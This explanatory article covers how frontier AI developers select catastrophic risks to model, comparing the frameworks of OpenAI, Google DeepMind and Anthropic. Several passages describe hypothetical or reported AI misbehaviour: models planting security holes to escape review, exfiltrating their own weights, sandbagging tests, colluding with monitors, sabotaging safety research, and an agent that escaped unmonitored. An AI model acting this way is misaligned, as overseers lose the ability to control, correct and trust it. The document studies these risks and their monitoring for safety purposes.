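# How AI developers decide which catastrophic risks to model: misuse, misalignment and dual-use research

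## What a threat model is, and three pathways to catastrophic harm

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, publish what are usually called Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which set out how they plan to handle the gravest risks from their models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most of these frameworks concentrate on three subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways. Many other disasters are conceivable, but a developer has to design tests and pay for safeguards for each one it takes on. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, limiting access, monitoring use and protecting the model from theft.

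Developers use threat models to decide what to test and what to guard against. A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, the steps that would lead to it, and what the AI model adds at each step.

### From computer security to AI

AI developers adapted threat modelling from cybersecurity and national security, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). (The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.) In the 1990s, security engineers began to draw an attack on a computer system as a tree, with the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it as leaves. In 2011, computer scientists at Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer, applied the military idea of a kill chain to network intrusions, splitting them into phases that each give the defender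 a chance to stop the attack. Analysts can start from a disaster, such as the release of a biological weapon, and ask how a model could help cause it. They can also start from what a model can do and ask where that could lead. The Forum recommends doing both.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the parts of a finished scenario. For example, the actor might be a criminal group that wants to shut down a regional power company. The analyst writes down the group's skills, tools and money. The steps run from finding a way into the network to disabling the equipment. One of them is the bottleneck, the step at which a group like this would normally fail, perhaps because it cannot find a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The AI model's contribution is its help at that step and the others. The harm is a region without electricity,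 and the deaths and costs that follow.

The bottleneck gets special attention because an attack succeeds only if every step does. The overall chance of success is therefore the product of the chances of the steps. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a 90% chance of completing each of the easier steps and a 1% chance of completing the hardest. Help that makes one of the easier steps certain multiplies the overall chance by about 1.1, while help that raises the hardest step to 10% multiplies it by ten. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly advises developers to focus their safety effort where malicious actors face the largest obstacles.

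The Frontier Model Forum says a risk belongs in a frontier framework if it meets four criteria: the model adds something that existing tools do not, the damage is severe and large in scale, there is a credible (though possibly unlikely) route to it, and the harm comes quickly or is hard to reverse. The word "catastrophic" refers to the severity and scale of the damage. It has no agreed meaning beyond harm on the scale of mass death or lasting damage to society, so each developer and each law sets its own threshold. The UK's National Risk Register, which the Forum cites, sets the threshold at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses the word to mean several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order.

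Chin also objects to the term "threat modelling" because it implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no obvious one. He instead maps a hazard (a model with biological capabilities), an event (the release of a biological agent) and a consequence (mass injury and death). In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) also call for an estimate of how likely and how severe each pathway is. Making these estimates is the hard part. Nuclear engineers can count past component failures, but AI risk estimates are mostly qualitative, and where numbers exist they often come from expert consultation.

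### Three pathways from a model to a harm

A pathway is one causal route from an AI model to a harm. The three main pathways differ in who intends the harm and in how many human decisions lie between the model and the harm.

In direct misuse, a person knowingly uses a model to carry out a harmful act. For example, someone with little training who is trying to make a chemical weapon might ask a model why the last attempt failed, then follow the answer. The intent is human, and one person or group makes all the remaining decisions. The weapon in this example is a known one, meaning that its kind already exists, whereas a novel weapon is designed to be worse than anything seen so far. The Frontier Model Forum pairs known chemical weapons with people of low or moderate skill, and novel biological weapons with highly skilled people.

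Misalignment means that a model acts on aims or reasoning that its developer and users did not intend and would reject. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a coding system whose training rewards it for getting its changes to a program accepted. The system learns to pursue acceptance instead of writing good code. Once the developers trust it with more permissions and less oversight, it slips in a security hole that later lets it release code without review. No person wants this outcome. People did decide to deploy the system and widen its permissions, but there may be no human decision between the model's action and the damage.

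The third pathway is dual-use research, a descriptive label rather than any developer's official category. A model speeds up research with legitimate uses, and the resulting knowledge, tools or skills make a later harm easier. For example, a vaccine laboratory might use a model to develop a better way of predicting how viruses escape immunity, then publish the method. Years later, a different group could use it to plan a weapon. The laboratory intended no harm, and the attack would depend on separate decisions by several people to do the research, publish it, adopt it for another purpose and carry out the attack. This long chain makes the pathway difficult for a developer to guard. The developer may recognize a request for help with a weapon, but it would see the laboratory's requests as the ordinary science they are.

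Some cases are hard to assign to a single pathway. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned model that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the developer's computers. The model started the plan, but the person knowingly took part, and either could have failed without the other. Shah and colleagues propose applying the protections against both misuse and misalignment, but leave open whether such combinations need protections of their own.

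### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

That case comes from a broader scheme in which Shah and colleagues group risks by structural features, such as which actor has bad intent, because different adversaries call for different defences. For example, a company can screen and lock out bad users, but it has to oversee and contain a bad model. The paper develops defences for only two of the scheme's four areas.

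| Area | What happens | Example | Defences developed in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker attacks critical infrastructure with a model's help | Yes |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | A model gives convincing answers that it knows to be wrong | Yes |
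| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | An agent overloads a power line that, unknown to it, needs maintenance | No |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems interact, and no single one is at fault | Societies gradually hand political and economic control to AI systems | No |

"Knowingly" is used broadly here. A model counts as knowing anything present in the system or its training, even if it could not state the reason for its behavior. A loan-assessment system with a learned bias against a minority is therefore misaligned. If a system jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral, it has made a mistake but is not misaligned, because that fact was not in the system or its training.

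Dual-use research falls into more than one category. Shah and colleagues list it first under misuse, because a model could help someone find more potent variants of a biological agent or make an agent harder to trace. They also list automated AI research under misuse, meaning AI systems that do the work of AI researchers and engineers, because it could bring dangerous systems sooner. This placement is a little strange, because a company that automates its own research is not instructing a model to cause harm and so does not fit the paper's own definition of misuse.

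Research that causes unexpected harm falls under mistakes. An example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural ones. If scientists had not warned about it, an AI system might have developed it without understanding the danger. Slow, unintended harms, such as a gradual shift in the balance between attack and defence, fall under structural risks.

The vaccine laboratory case therefore doesn't fit clearly into any category. The laboratory's own use of the model was not misuse, and the attacker may never have used the model. Shah and colleagues set aside mistakes because ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from them very unlikely, and structural risks because they often call for new norms or institutions, which no developer can supply alone. But these exclusions also leave out parts of the dual-use channel. The paper lists the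 development of harmful technologies, along with military use, as the only two settings in which a mistake could plausibly lead to severe harm.

### Uplift, thresholds and baselines

For direct misuse, the central quantity in a threat model is uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than with the other tools available. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find provides no uplift, even if its answers look alarming. Researchers can measure uplift by comparing how well people do a difficult task with and without a model. For weapons and cyberattacks, the comparison is typically with internet searches, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

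A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) finds that the published frameworks use slight variations on one core threshold, which is whether a model can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. Developers then look for tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability and test each new model on them.

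According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers set limits on ability rather than risk because ability is easier to measure. A limit on risk itself would be more direct, but nobody can estimate future risks reliably enough to apply it. A limit on the computing power used in training is the easiest to check but the poorest guide to danger. Limits on ability are a compromise, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that they make safeguards harder to justify and calibrate, because the trigger is no longer tied to a concrete scenario of harm. They are also loosely worded, with terms such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material" uplift. The Forum concedes that developers must judge for themselves what those words require.

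Risk, like uplift, is usually measured by comparison with a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk as the difference from some baseline and absolute risk as the total. For one company among several, marginal risk is the risk it adds to what the others already cause, and absolute risk includes both. Marginal risk is easier to assess because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence on their overall probability.

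An estimate of marginal risk depends on the baseline, which might be the world with the technology of 2023, the company's previous model, or the most dangerous model a competitor has already released. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently specify which kind they use. The argument for comparing with competitors is that if an equally capable model is already on the market without protections, a company that protects its own may bear the cost and leave the world hardly any safer.

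Williams and colleagues doubt that this works in practice. A company can rarely verify how capable or well protected another company's model is. Some risks grow with the number of users, and two models with different strengths may do more damage together. Even if the reasoning holds for each release, small increases in risk can add up unnoticed. They note that a regulator would be unlikely to relax an airline's safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. A fixed baseline avoids this gradual increase, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that it can put a careful company at a disadvantage when others proceed with weaker safeguards.

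Comparing risk with and without an AI model works better for some of the three pathways than for others. For misuse, analysts can estimate how often attacks happen without AI and add the model's contribution. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes this approach, but acknowledges that there is no such baseline for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because these cannot occur without the AI. For dual-use research, the baseline would be the pace of discovery without the model and how people would later have used those discoveries, which nobody can observe directly.

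### Expected damage, with invented numbers

To compare pathways at all, an analyst needs a common unit. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continuously, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period. In other words, expected damage is the probability of each harm times its size, summed over the harms:

expected damage = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + …

Here p is the probability of a harm within the period and h is its size. To find how much risk a model adds, the analyst replaces each probability with the change that the model makes to it. The change must be absolute because the same percentage rise can mean very different amounts of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

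Suppose that a new model makes two pathways more likely. All the numbers below are invented, and they describe no real system or forecast.

| | Added probability per year | Deaths if it happens | Added expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway A | 0.1 percentage points (1 in 1,000) | 1 million | 1,000 |
| Pathway B, first estimate | 0.001 percentage points (1 in 100,000) | 1 billion | 10,000 |
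| Pathway B, lower estimate | 0.00005 percentage points (1 in 2 million) | 1 billion | 500 |

On the first estimate, B's expected harm is ten times A's, although B is a hundred times less likely. On the lower estimate, B's expected harm is half of A's, so the ranking flips. The two are equal when B's added probability is 0.0001 percentage points, or one in a million, a year. The ranking therefore depends on the least certain figure in the table, and no historical record could show whether that probability is above or below one in a million, because the event has never happened.

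Giving the two estimates equal weight yields 5,250 expected deaths for B, but this does not resolve the difficulty. B ranks first as long as the higher estimate has more than about a 5 percent chance of being correct. Some will see that as a good reason to put B first. Others will object that this method would prioritize any sufficiently terrible scenario whose probability nobody can prove to be negligible. The Frontier Model Forum's requirement of a credible pathway partly guards against such scenarios, but it does not specify how much evidence makes a pathway credible. Two developers who agree on every test result can therefore choose different threat models because they disagree about a probability that none of the tests measures.

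## How OpenAI and Google DeepMind choose which risks to track

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which dangerous abilities to test for and when a model needs stronger safeguards. Under the trial version, published in December 2023, a model's level of risk could stop OpenAI from deploying it or developing it further, according to the summary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The current version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from April 2025 and rearranges the four original risk categories.

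| Category in December 2023 | What OpenAI did with it in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Kept biological and chemical capabilities as a Tracked Category; moved nuclear and radiological ones to a Research Category |
| Cybersecurity | Kept it as a Tracked Category |
| Persuasion | Removed it from the framework |
| Model autonomy | Split it into AI self-improvement (Tracked), long-range autonomy (Research), and autonomous replication and adaptation (Research) |

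Long-range autonomy means carrying out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. Autonomous replication and adaptation means a model surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources. OpenAI created two more Research Categories, one for sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a safety test than in real use, and one for undermining safeguards.

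### The five tests

OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category if the risk it creates passes five tests:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of ability that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
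- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome (at that scale, at that cost, or with that kind of attacker) using existing tools without frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of a baseline.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

OpenAI says that Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly informed this list. Meta started from the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent and worked back to what a model would have to contribute. Four of OpenAI's five tests also closely match the Frontier Model Forum's criteria, and these four concern the harm itself. The fifth, "measurable", concerns the state of the science of testing, so a risk could pass the other four and still fail because nobody knows how to test for it.

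### What each status commits OpenAI to

OpenAI keeps a threat model for each Tracked Category, and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews and approves it. OpenAI then tests every new frontier model it plans to release and compares the results with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. OpenAI must secure such a model during development and have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even while developing it. In 2025 the company had not yet specified those safeguards, so its rule for all three Tracked Categories was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had.

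The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

OpenAI has much lighter duties for a Research Category than for a Tracked Category. It promises to develop the threat model, invest in better tests and share summaries of its findings where feasible. A worrying result does not delay a release by itself, but it can matter if the model has also reached High or Critical in a Tracked Category. For example, if a model with High cyber ability is also good at undermining safeguards, OpenAI's listed response is to require a safety argument that still holds despite the model's ability to undermine them.

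### Three candidates

Biological misuse passes all five tests without much argument. OpenAI divides making a biological weapon into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release, and tests models on the sensitive knowledge each stage requires, including how to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. It estimates that spreading the ability to make a new agent as dangerous as anthrax or smallpox could cause millions of deaths. The High threshold includes the "net new" test, since the model must give someone with only a basic technical background meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would. Nobody can recall a pathogen after its release. Measurement is the least certain part, because a model's answers about laboratory work are only a stand-in for what a person could do with them.

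Persuasion is harder to classify. OpenAI says that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that the risks do not fit its criteria, which rest on a specific definition of severe harm. It does not go through the tests one by one, but the likely failures are easy to guess. An influence campaign might swing an election, a harm with no death toll and no obvious financial cost. Its effects build up over months, and opponents can respond. Propaganda is also much older than AI, but persuasion might still pass the "net new" test, which considers cost, because a model can hold millions of individual conversations very cheaply.

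According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now handles mass manipulation through other policies, including investigations of influence operations and limits on using its products for political campaigning. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the change as a decision that mass manipulation was no longer a critical risk.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds OpenAI's reasons unconvincing. He points to the 2023 version's Critical threshold for persuasion, which described content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. He argues that society could not cope with a model that could produce such content, even with advance warning, and that a preparedness framework is meant to track risks long before they become problems.

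The Research Categories strengthen his case. OpenAI created them for capabilities that fail the five tests but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. Failing the tests explains why OpenAI does not track persuasion, but to leave it out of the Research Categories too, OpenAI would have to believe that persuasion could not even contribute to severe harm. That is hard to believe of a model that could, for example, talk a grid operator into cutting off a city's power. OpenAI partly concedes the point, because its definition of long-range autonomy includes the ability to trick people as part of an attack.

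The third candidate is a model that undermines its own safeguards. OpenAI's examples include deceiving its overseers, colluding with the models that monitor it, and planting vulnerabilities in safeguard code. The path to harm is plausible, no tool available in 2021 could have done this, and the damage might be irreversible by the time anyone noticed. OpenAI still made it a Research Category. It says it does this when a capability needs more research before anyone can measure it rigorously, or when the capability does no direct harm but could weaken the protections against tracked risks. Both reasons seem to apply here.

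### Why "measurable" favours misuse

OpenAI defines undermining safeguards as an "ability and propensity", whereas it defines its Tracked Categories as abilities alone. Abilities are much easier to test than propensities. To test for biological skill, OpenAI takes a version of the model that almost never refuses, gives it the best available tools and sees how well it does. A high score shows that the model has the skill, while a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't. OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound on the model's ability, but testers can reduce the uncertainty by trying harder to elicit the skill.

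Propensity is what a model tends to do without being told to. A model may behave well in a test only because it recognizes the test. Removing the model's refusals does not help, because it changes the behaviour that testers want to observe. Tests can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model sabotages a safeguard once in every 100,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks would have about a 99% chance of finding nothing, but a company that gives the model a million tasks each day should expect about ten acts of sabotage a day.

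Requiring a risk to be "measurable" makes practical sense, because a threshold will never trigger anything if no test can detect that a model has crossed it. But how easily a risk can be measured has nothing to do with how large it is.

OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons shows that the test can also exclude misuse risks. Few people would dispute that the harm from nuclear weapons is severe enough. The company moved them to a Research Category because much of the necessary expertise is classified, so it cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It also cites physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material.

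OpenAI also addresses misalignment through its safeguards, planning separate ones against malicious users and misaligned models. A model with High cyber ability needs protection against misalignment before OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally. OpenAI is concerned that a model with both hacking skill and long-range autonomy could get around the isolation and monitoring that the company relies on to control every other risk. This approach has the advantage that OpenAI does not have to prove a model is misaligned before guarding against the possibility, but it only works if OpenAI tracks the right dangerous skills.

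### Why slow research effects tend to fail

The tests also make it harder to track risks from dual-use research. In the previous section's example, a vaccine laboratory used a model to develop a method and then published it in a journal. An attacker who uses the method five years later doesn't need AI. The laboratory might also have found the method later without AI. In that case, the model only brought the discovery forward, and the "net new" test has no clear way to count earlier discovery because it is about whether an outcome is possible.

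The delay also means that the harm is not instantaneous and that others have five years to develop a countermeasure. The risk would also be difficult to measure, because OpenAI would have to test for skill at vaccine research.

OpenAI could still track indirect harm from published methods under its "irremediable" criterion, since nobody can unpublish a method. It made a similar argument for AI self-improvement, which it calls a plausible, net new and potentially irremediable risk. That harm is also indirect, because faster AI research could produce new capabilities and dangers more quickly than OpenAI's oversight could handle.

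OpenAI can observe whether its own research is speeding up. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. One sign of the Critical threshold is that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No AI developer can observe as closely what its customers' laboratories discover, much less what readers of those laboratories' papers do next.

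### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. But in July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in August OpenAI found that its upcoming Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company would revise the framework and described the changes it had already made.

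OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It began requiring stronger isolation for programs that run model-written code, and more evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

The biggest practical change was to monitoring. OpenAI had concentrated on the uses it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. Under the new rules, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff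 to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It recommended that developers track whether models recognize when they are being tested, and set levels at which this would block further progress. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

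By 18 November, OpenAI required one safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and another before its release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company also signed agreements with four outside evaluators. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

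These changes give much more weight to how a model behaves, which the 2025 framework had left largely to its Research Categories. Which models get the strictest treatment still depends on capability. For example, the monitoring rule applies to models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

It is unclear whether a new framework is in force. In late September OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that on 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical, up from High for the previous cyber model. The 2025 thresholds were therefore still in use. The 2025 rules would have allowed the release only if OpenAI had already settled what safeguards a Critical model needs.

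### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The latest version on its *Frontier Safety* page is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. The main thresholds in the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are "critical capability levels". To set one, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and works out the minimum abilities it would need to do so. Version 3.1 added lower thresholds, called "tracked capability levels", for significant but less than severe harm.

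| Level | What the model does | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift (critical) | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift (critical) | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (critical, exploratory) | Changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings so much that it adds expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
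| AI research acceleration (critical) | Has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| AI research automation (critical) | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a similar cost | 4 |
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out a significant loss of human control | No fixed level |

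The security numbers follow a scale for protecting model weights from theft, made by RAND, an American research institute. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also have a tracked level. All the misuse levels compare the harm with a world without generative AI. This baseline is fixed, like OpenAI's, which is the tools available in 2021.

Google DeepMind has no published checklist like OpenAI's for deciding which risk domains to track. It says it considers a wide range of risks, draws on internal expertise and outside research, and selects the domains where early research suggests significant or severe harm is most likely. This gives it more freedom to include a risk that is hard to measure, but outsiders can't easily tell why a risk is missing. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review published on Substack, praises the tracked levels but criticizes the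 framework for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability.

Persuasion is an example of how much freedom developers have in choosing which risks to track. Google DeepMind agrees that manipulation would cause harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, but it treats these as reasons to avoid very expensive security, and it still tests for the capability. It also acknowledges the research is at an early stage and the threshold may change substantially. OpenAI could have taken the same approach to persuasion.

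For misalignment, Google DeepMind first tests whether a model could evade basic oversight if it tried, which is easier to find out than whether it would try. The company considers the risk acceptable if the model is below the stealth level. Once a model reaches that level, the company periodically assesses the remaining risk, taking into account the model's tendencies and the defences around it. This approach depends on testers detecting this ability before a model becomes good enough to hide it.

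Google DeepMind has no separate critical level for misalignment. For severe harm of this kind, it relies on its two AI research levels, where it expects the risks from misalignment, misuse and wider structural changes to increase. Like OpenAI, it can use evidence of how much its own research has sped up to judge whether a model has reached those levels.

A model that reaches the cyber level needs deployment safeguards only before external release. The safeguards for the stealth level also cover high-risk internal use, but the company requires neither set for further development. A break-in while a model is still being developed and tested could therefore fall outside both sets, although the company says it applies some safety and security measures throughout development.

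Both companies also allow themselves to adjust their safeguards when a competitor takes less care. Google DeepMind considers the abilities and protections of other public models as one factor in its routine assessments. OpenAI sets stricter conditions. Before relaxing its safeguards, it must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions address some of the objections that Williams and colleagues raised to comparisons with competitors, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

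### What other developers include

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Naver. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and is another of OpenAI's four outside evaluators. One element the paper identifies is the capability threshold, which requires a developer to describe each danger as something a model can do. This requirement favours misuse risks in much the same way as OpenAI's "measurable" test.

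The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that most developers' frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both cover all three, though OpenAI only researches nuclear and radiological weapons and most forms of autonomy, rather than tracking them. Google DeepMind also provisionally includes manipulation, which is not one of these common risks. OpenAI covers manipulation only in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance.

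Neither company has a threshold for ordinary science whose results someone else later misuses. OpenAI comes closest with its Critical biological threshold, which a model reaches if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. That would cover an expert who set out to build a weapon with the model's help, but not obviously the vaccine laboratory, whose experts were trying to prevent disease.

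## How Anthropic narrowed its list to four threats

Anthropic concentrates on four threats and chooses them by looser rules than OpenAI. OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category only if it meets all five criteria, one of which is that the capability can be measured. Anthropic doesn't require a threat to meet every criterion on its list, and the list doesn't include measurability. The criteria appear in an appendix to Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the catastrophic risk from all of the company's models together. Anthropic also uses "catastrophic" for larger harms than OpenAI does, such as existential threats or a fundamental destabilization of global systems, while OpenAI's threshold is thousands of deaths.

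### The selection criteria

Anthropic looks for threats that could cause great damage and are likely to do so. In a footnote, it relates these criteria to expected damage, which it sometimes estimates roughly. At other times, it reasons informally about which threats would probably score highly on that measure.

AI must also have a clear role in creating the risk, beyond what other technologies and background conditions already contribute. This is close to OpenAI's "net new" test. Anthropic then gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change that pattern.

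Two secondary factors can move a threat up the list: whether work on it would prepare the company for other priority threats, and whether early warning signs would be hard to get and act on. The second matters because a developer can learn from and respond to a danger that first shows up in small accidents, but has to prevent it in advance if the first sign might be the catastrophe itself.

Anthropic argues for a short list on the grounds that studying a few risks closely produces sturdier safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin" over many. It adds that these safeguards often partly generalize. For example, it suggests that the filters it built against known weapons could also work against novel ones. This argument is reasonable for threats similar to those on the list, but a filter for chemistry questions will not help with a very different kind of danger. Anthropic studies other harms,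 including job losses and the encouragement of users' delusions, outside this process.

### The four threats and the three pathways

| Threat | What happens | Closest pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons (Anthropic's term is "non-novel") | Individuals or small groups with limited resources gain access to a weapon | Direct misuse |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | A group with moderate resources, perhaps including experts, creates and uses a weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Direct misuse, overlapping with dual-use research |
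| High-stakes sabotage | A model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions | Misalignment |
| Automated research and development | Models rapidly speed up progress in technical fields | Dual-use research, which can lead to misuse or misalignment |

Sabotage best illustrates how the criteria work, because most of its damage is indirect. A model that altered the results of safety research might kill nobody, but it could make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic gives the example of sabotage raising the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half, and concludes that the expected harm of the sabotage would be about half the expected harm of the catastrophe itself. For instance, if the chance of the catastrophe was 1%, sabotage would raise it to 1.5%. If there is only a 10% chance that the sabotage will happen, its expected harm falls to a twentieth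 of the catastrophe's.

Anthropic judges the chance of serious sabotage by how organisations use their models. It considers sabotage very unlikely if people closely review everything a model does, and highly plausible if models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with little oversight. Anthropic also expects work on sabotage to give it early practice with problems it will face elsewhere, which is one of the secondary factors in choosing threats.

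The sabotage threat is slightly broader than misalignment, since Anthropic includes innocent mistakes by a model in high-stakes situations. Automated research is harder to classify. Anthropic is concerned that rapid progress could upset the balance of power within and between nations if people stay in control of the research, and that the models doing it could cause a catastrophe themselves if they have dangerous goals of their own.

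Anthropic's list comes closest of the three companies' lists to covering dual-use research, because it describes one threat as automated research "in key domains", which could include biology. But the threshold for this threat measures the pace of AI progress, so a model that doubled the speed of vaccine research would not reach it. A laboratory publishing a method that someone else later misuses would again fall outside the thresholds, unless the model also crossed a weapons threshold.

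### What the historical check does to new threats

Applied literally, the check against history would rule out most of Anthropic's list. No AI model has sabotaged an organisation in a way that led to a catastrophe, automated research has never doubled the pace of a field, and nobody has released a weapon far worse than COVID-19. Even known chemical and biological weapons have little precedent, since small groups have rarely used them and none of those attacks has come near the scale Anthropic has in mind.

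All four threats therefore depend on the exception for cases where there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. Anthropic does not specify how strong those reasons have to be. For known weapons, the reason is that attackers have lacked expertise and a model might supply it, which can be partly tested. For sabotage, the reason is that organisations are giving models a kind of access that no software had before. That is plausible, but it does not establish how likely sabotage is.

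A clean record is also weak evidence of safety when it is short. Suppose a type of disaster has the same chance of happening every year. A century without one would rule out, at 95% confidence, an annual chance above about 3%, but three years without one would rule out only an annual chance above about 63%. Companies have given capable AI agents broad access for only a few years, and the agents have changed greatly in that time, so we can infer very little about the next few years from the absence of a catastrophe so far.

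The check is still useful because it requires anyone proposing a threat to explain why the future will differ from the past. This guards against prioritising a scenario just because it is terrible enough. But the check will tend to favour threats for which someone has already worked out a detailed story. A slow or diffuse harm, for which nobody can name the attacker or the moment of attack, will be less likely to qualify for the exception.

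### From misuse to a broader policy

Anthropic's list used to cover mostly misuse. In September 2023, the company published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework behind the risk reports. That version consisted of if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of ability, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. The company defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but gave few details about the higher ones until it better understood what they would require.

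Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set thresholds in two areas. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reached the first threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, and the second if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. For AI research, a model reached the first threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic, and the second if it could dramatically accelerate progress. Cyberattacks had no threshold but were under "ongoing assessment", and Anthropic left out persuasion, which it considered not yet sufficiently understood. To justify these priorities, it listed its sources of advice, including commissioned research, domain experts and forecasters.

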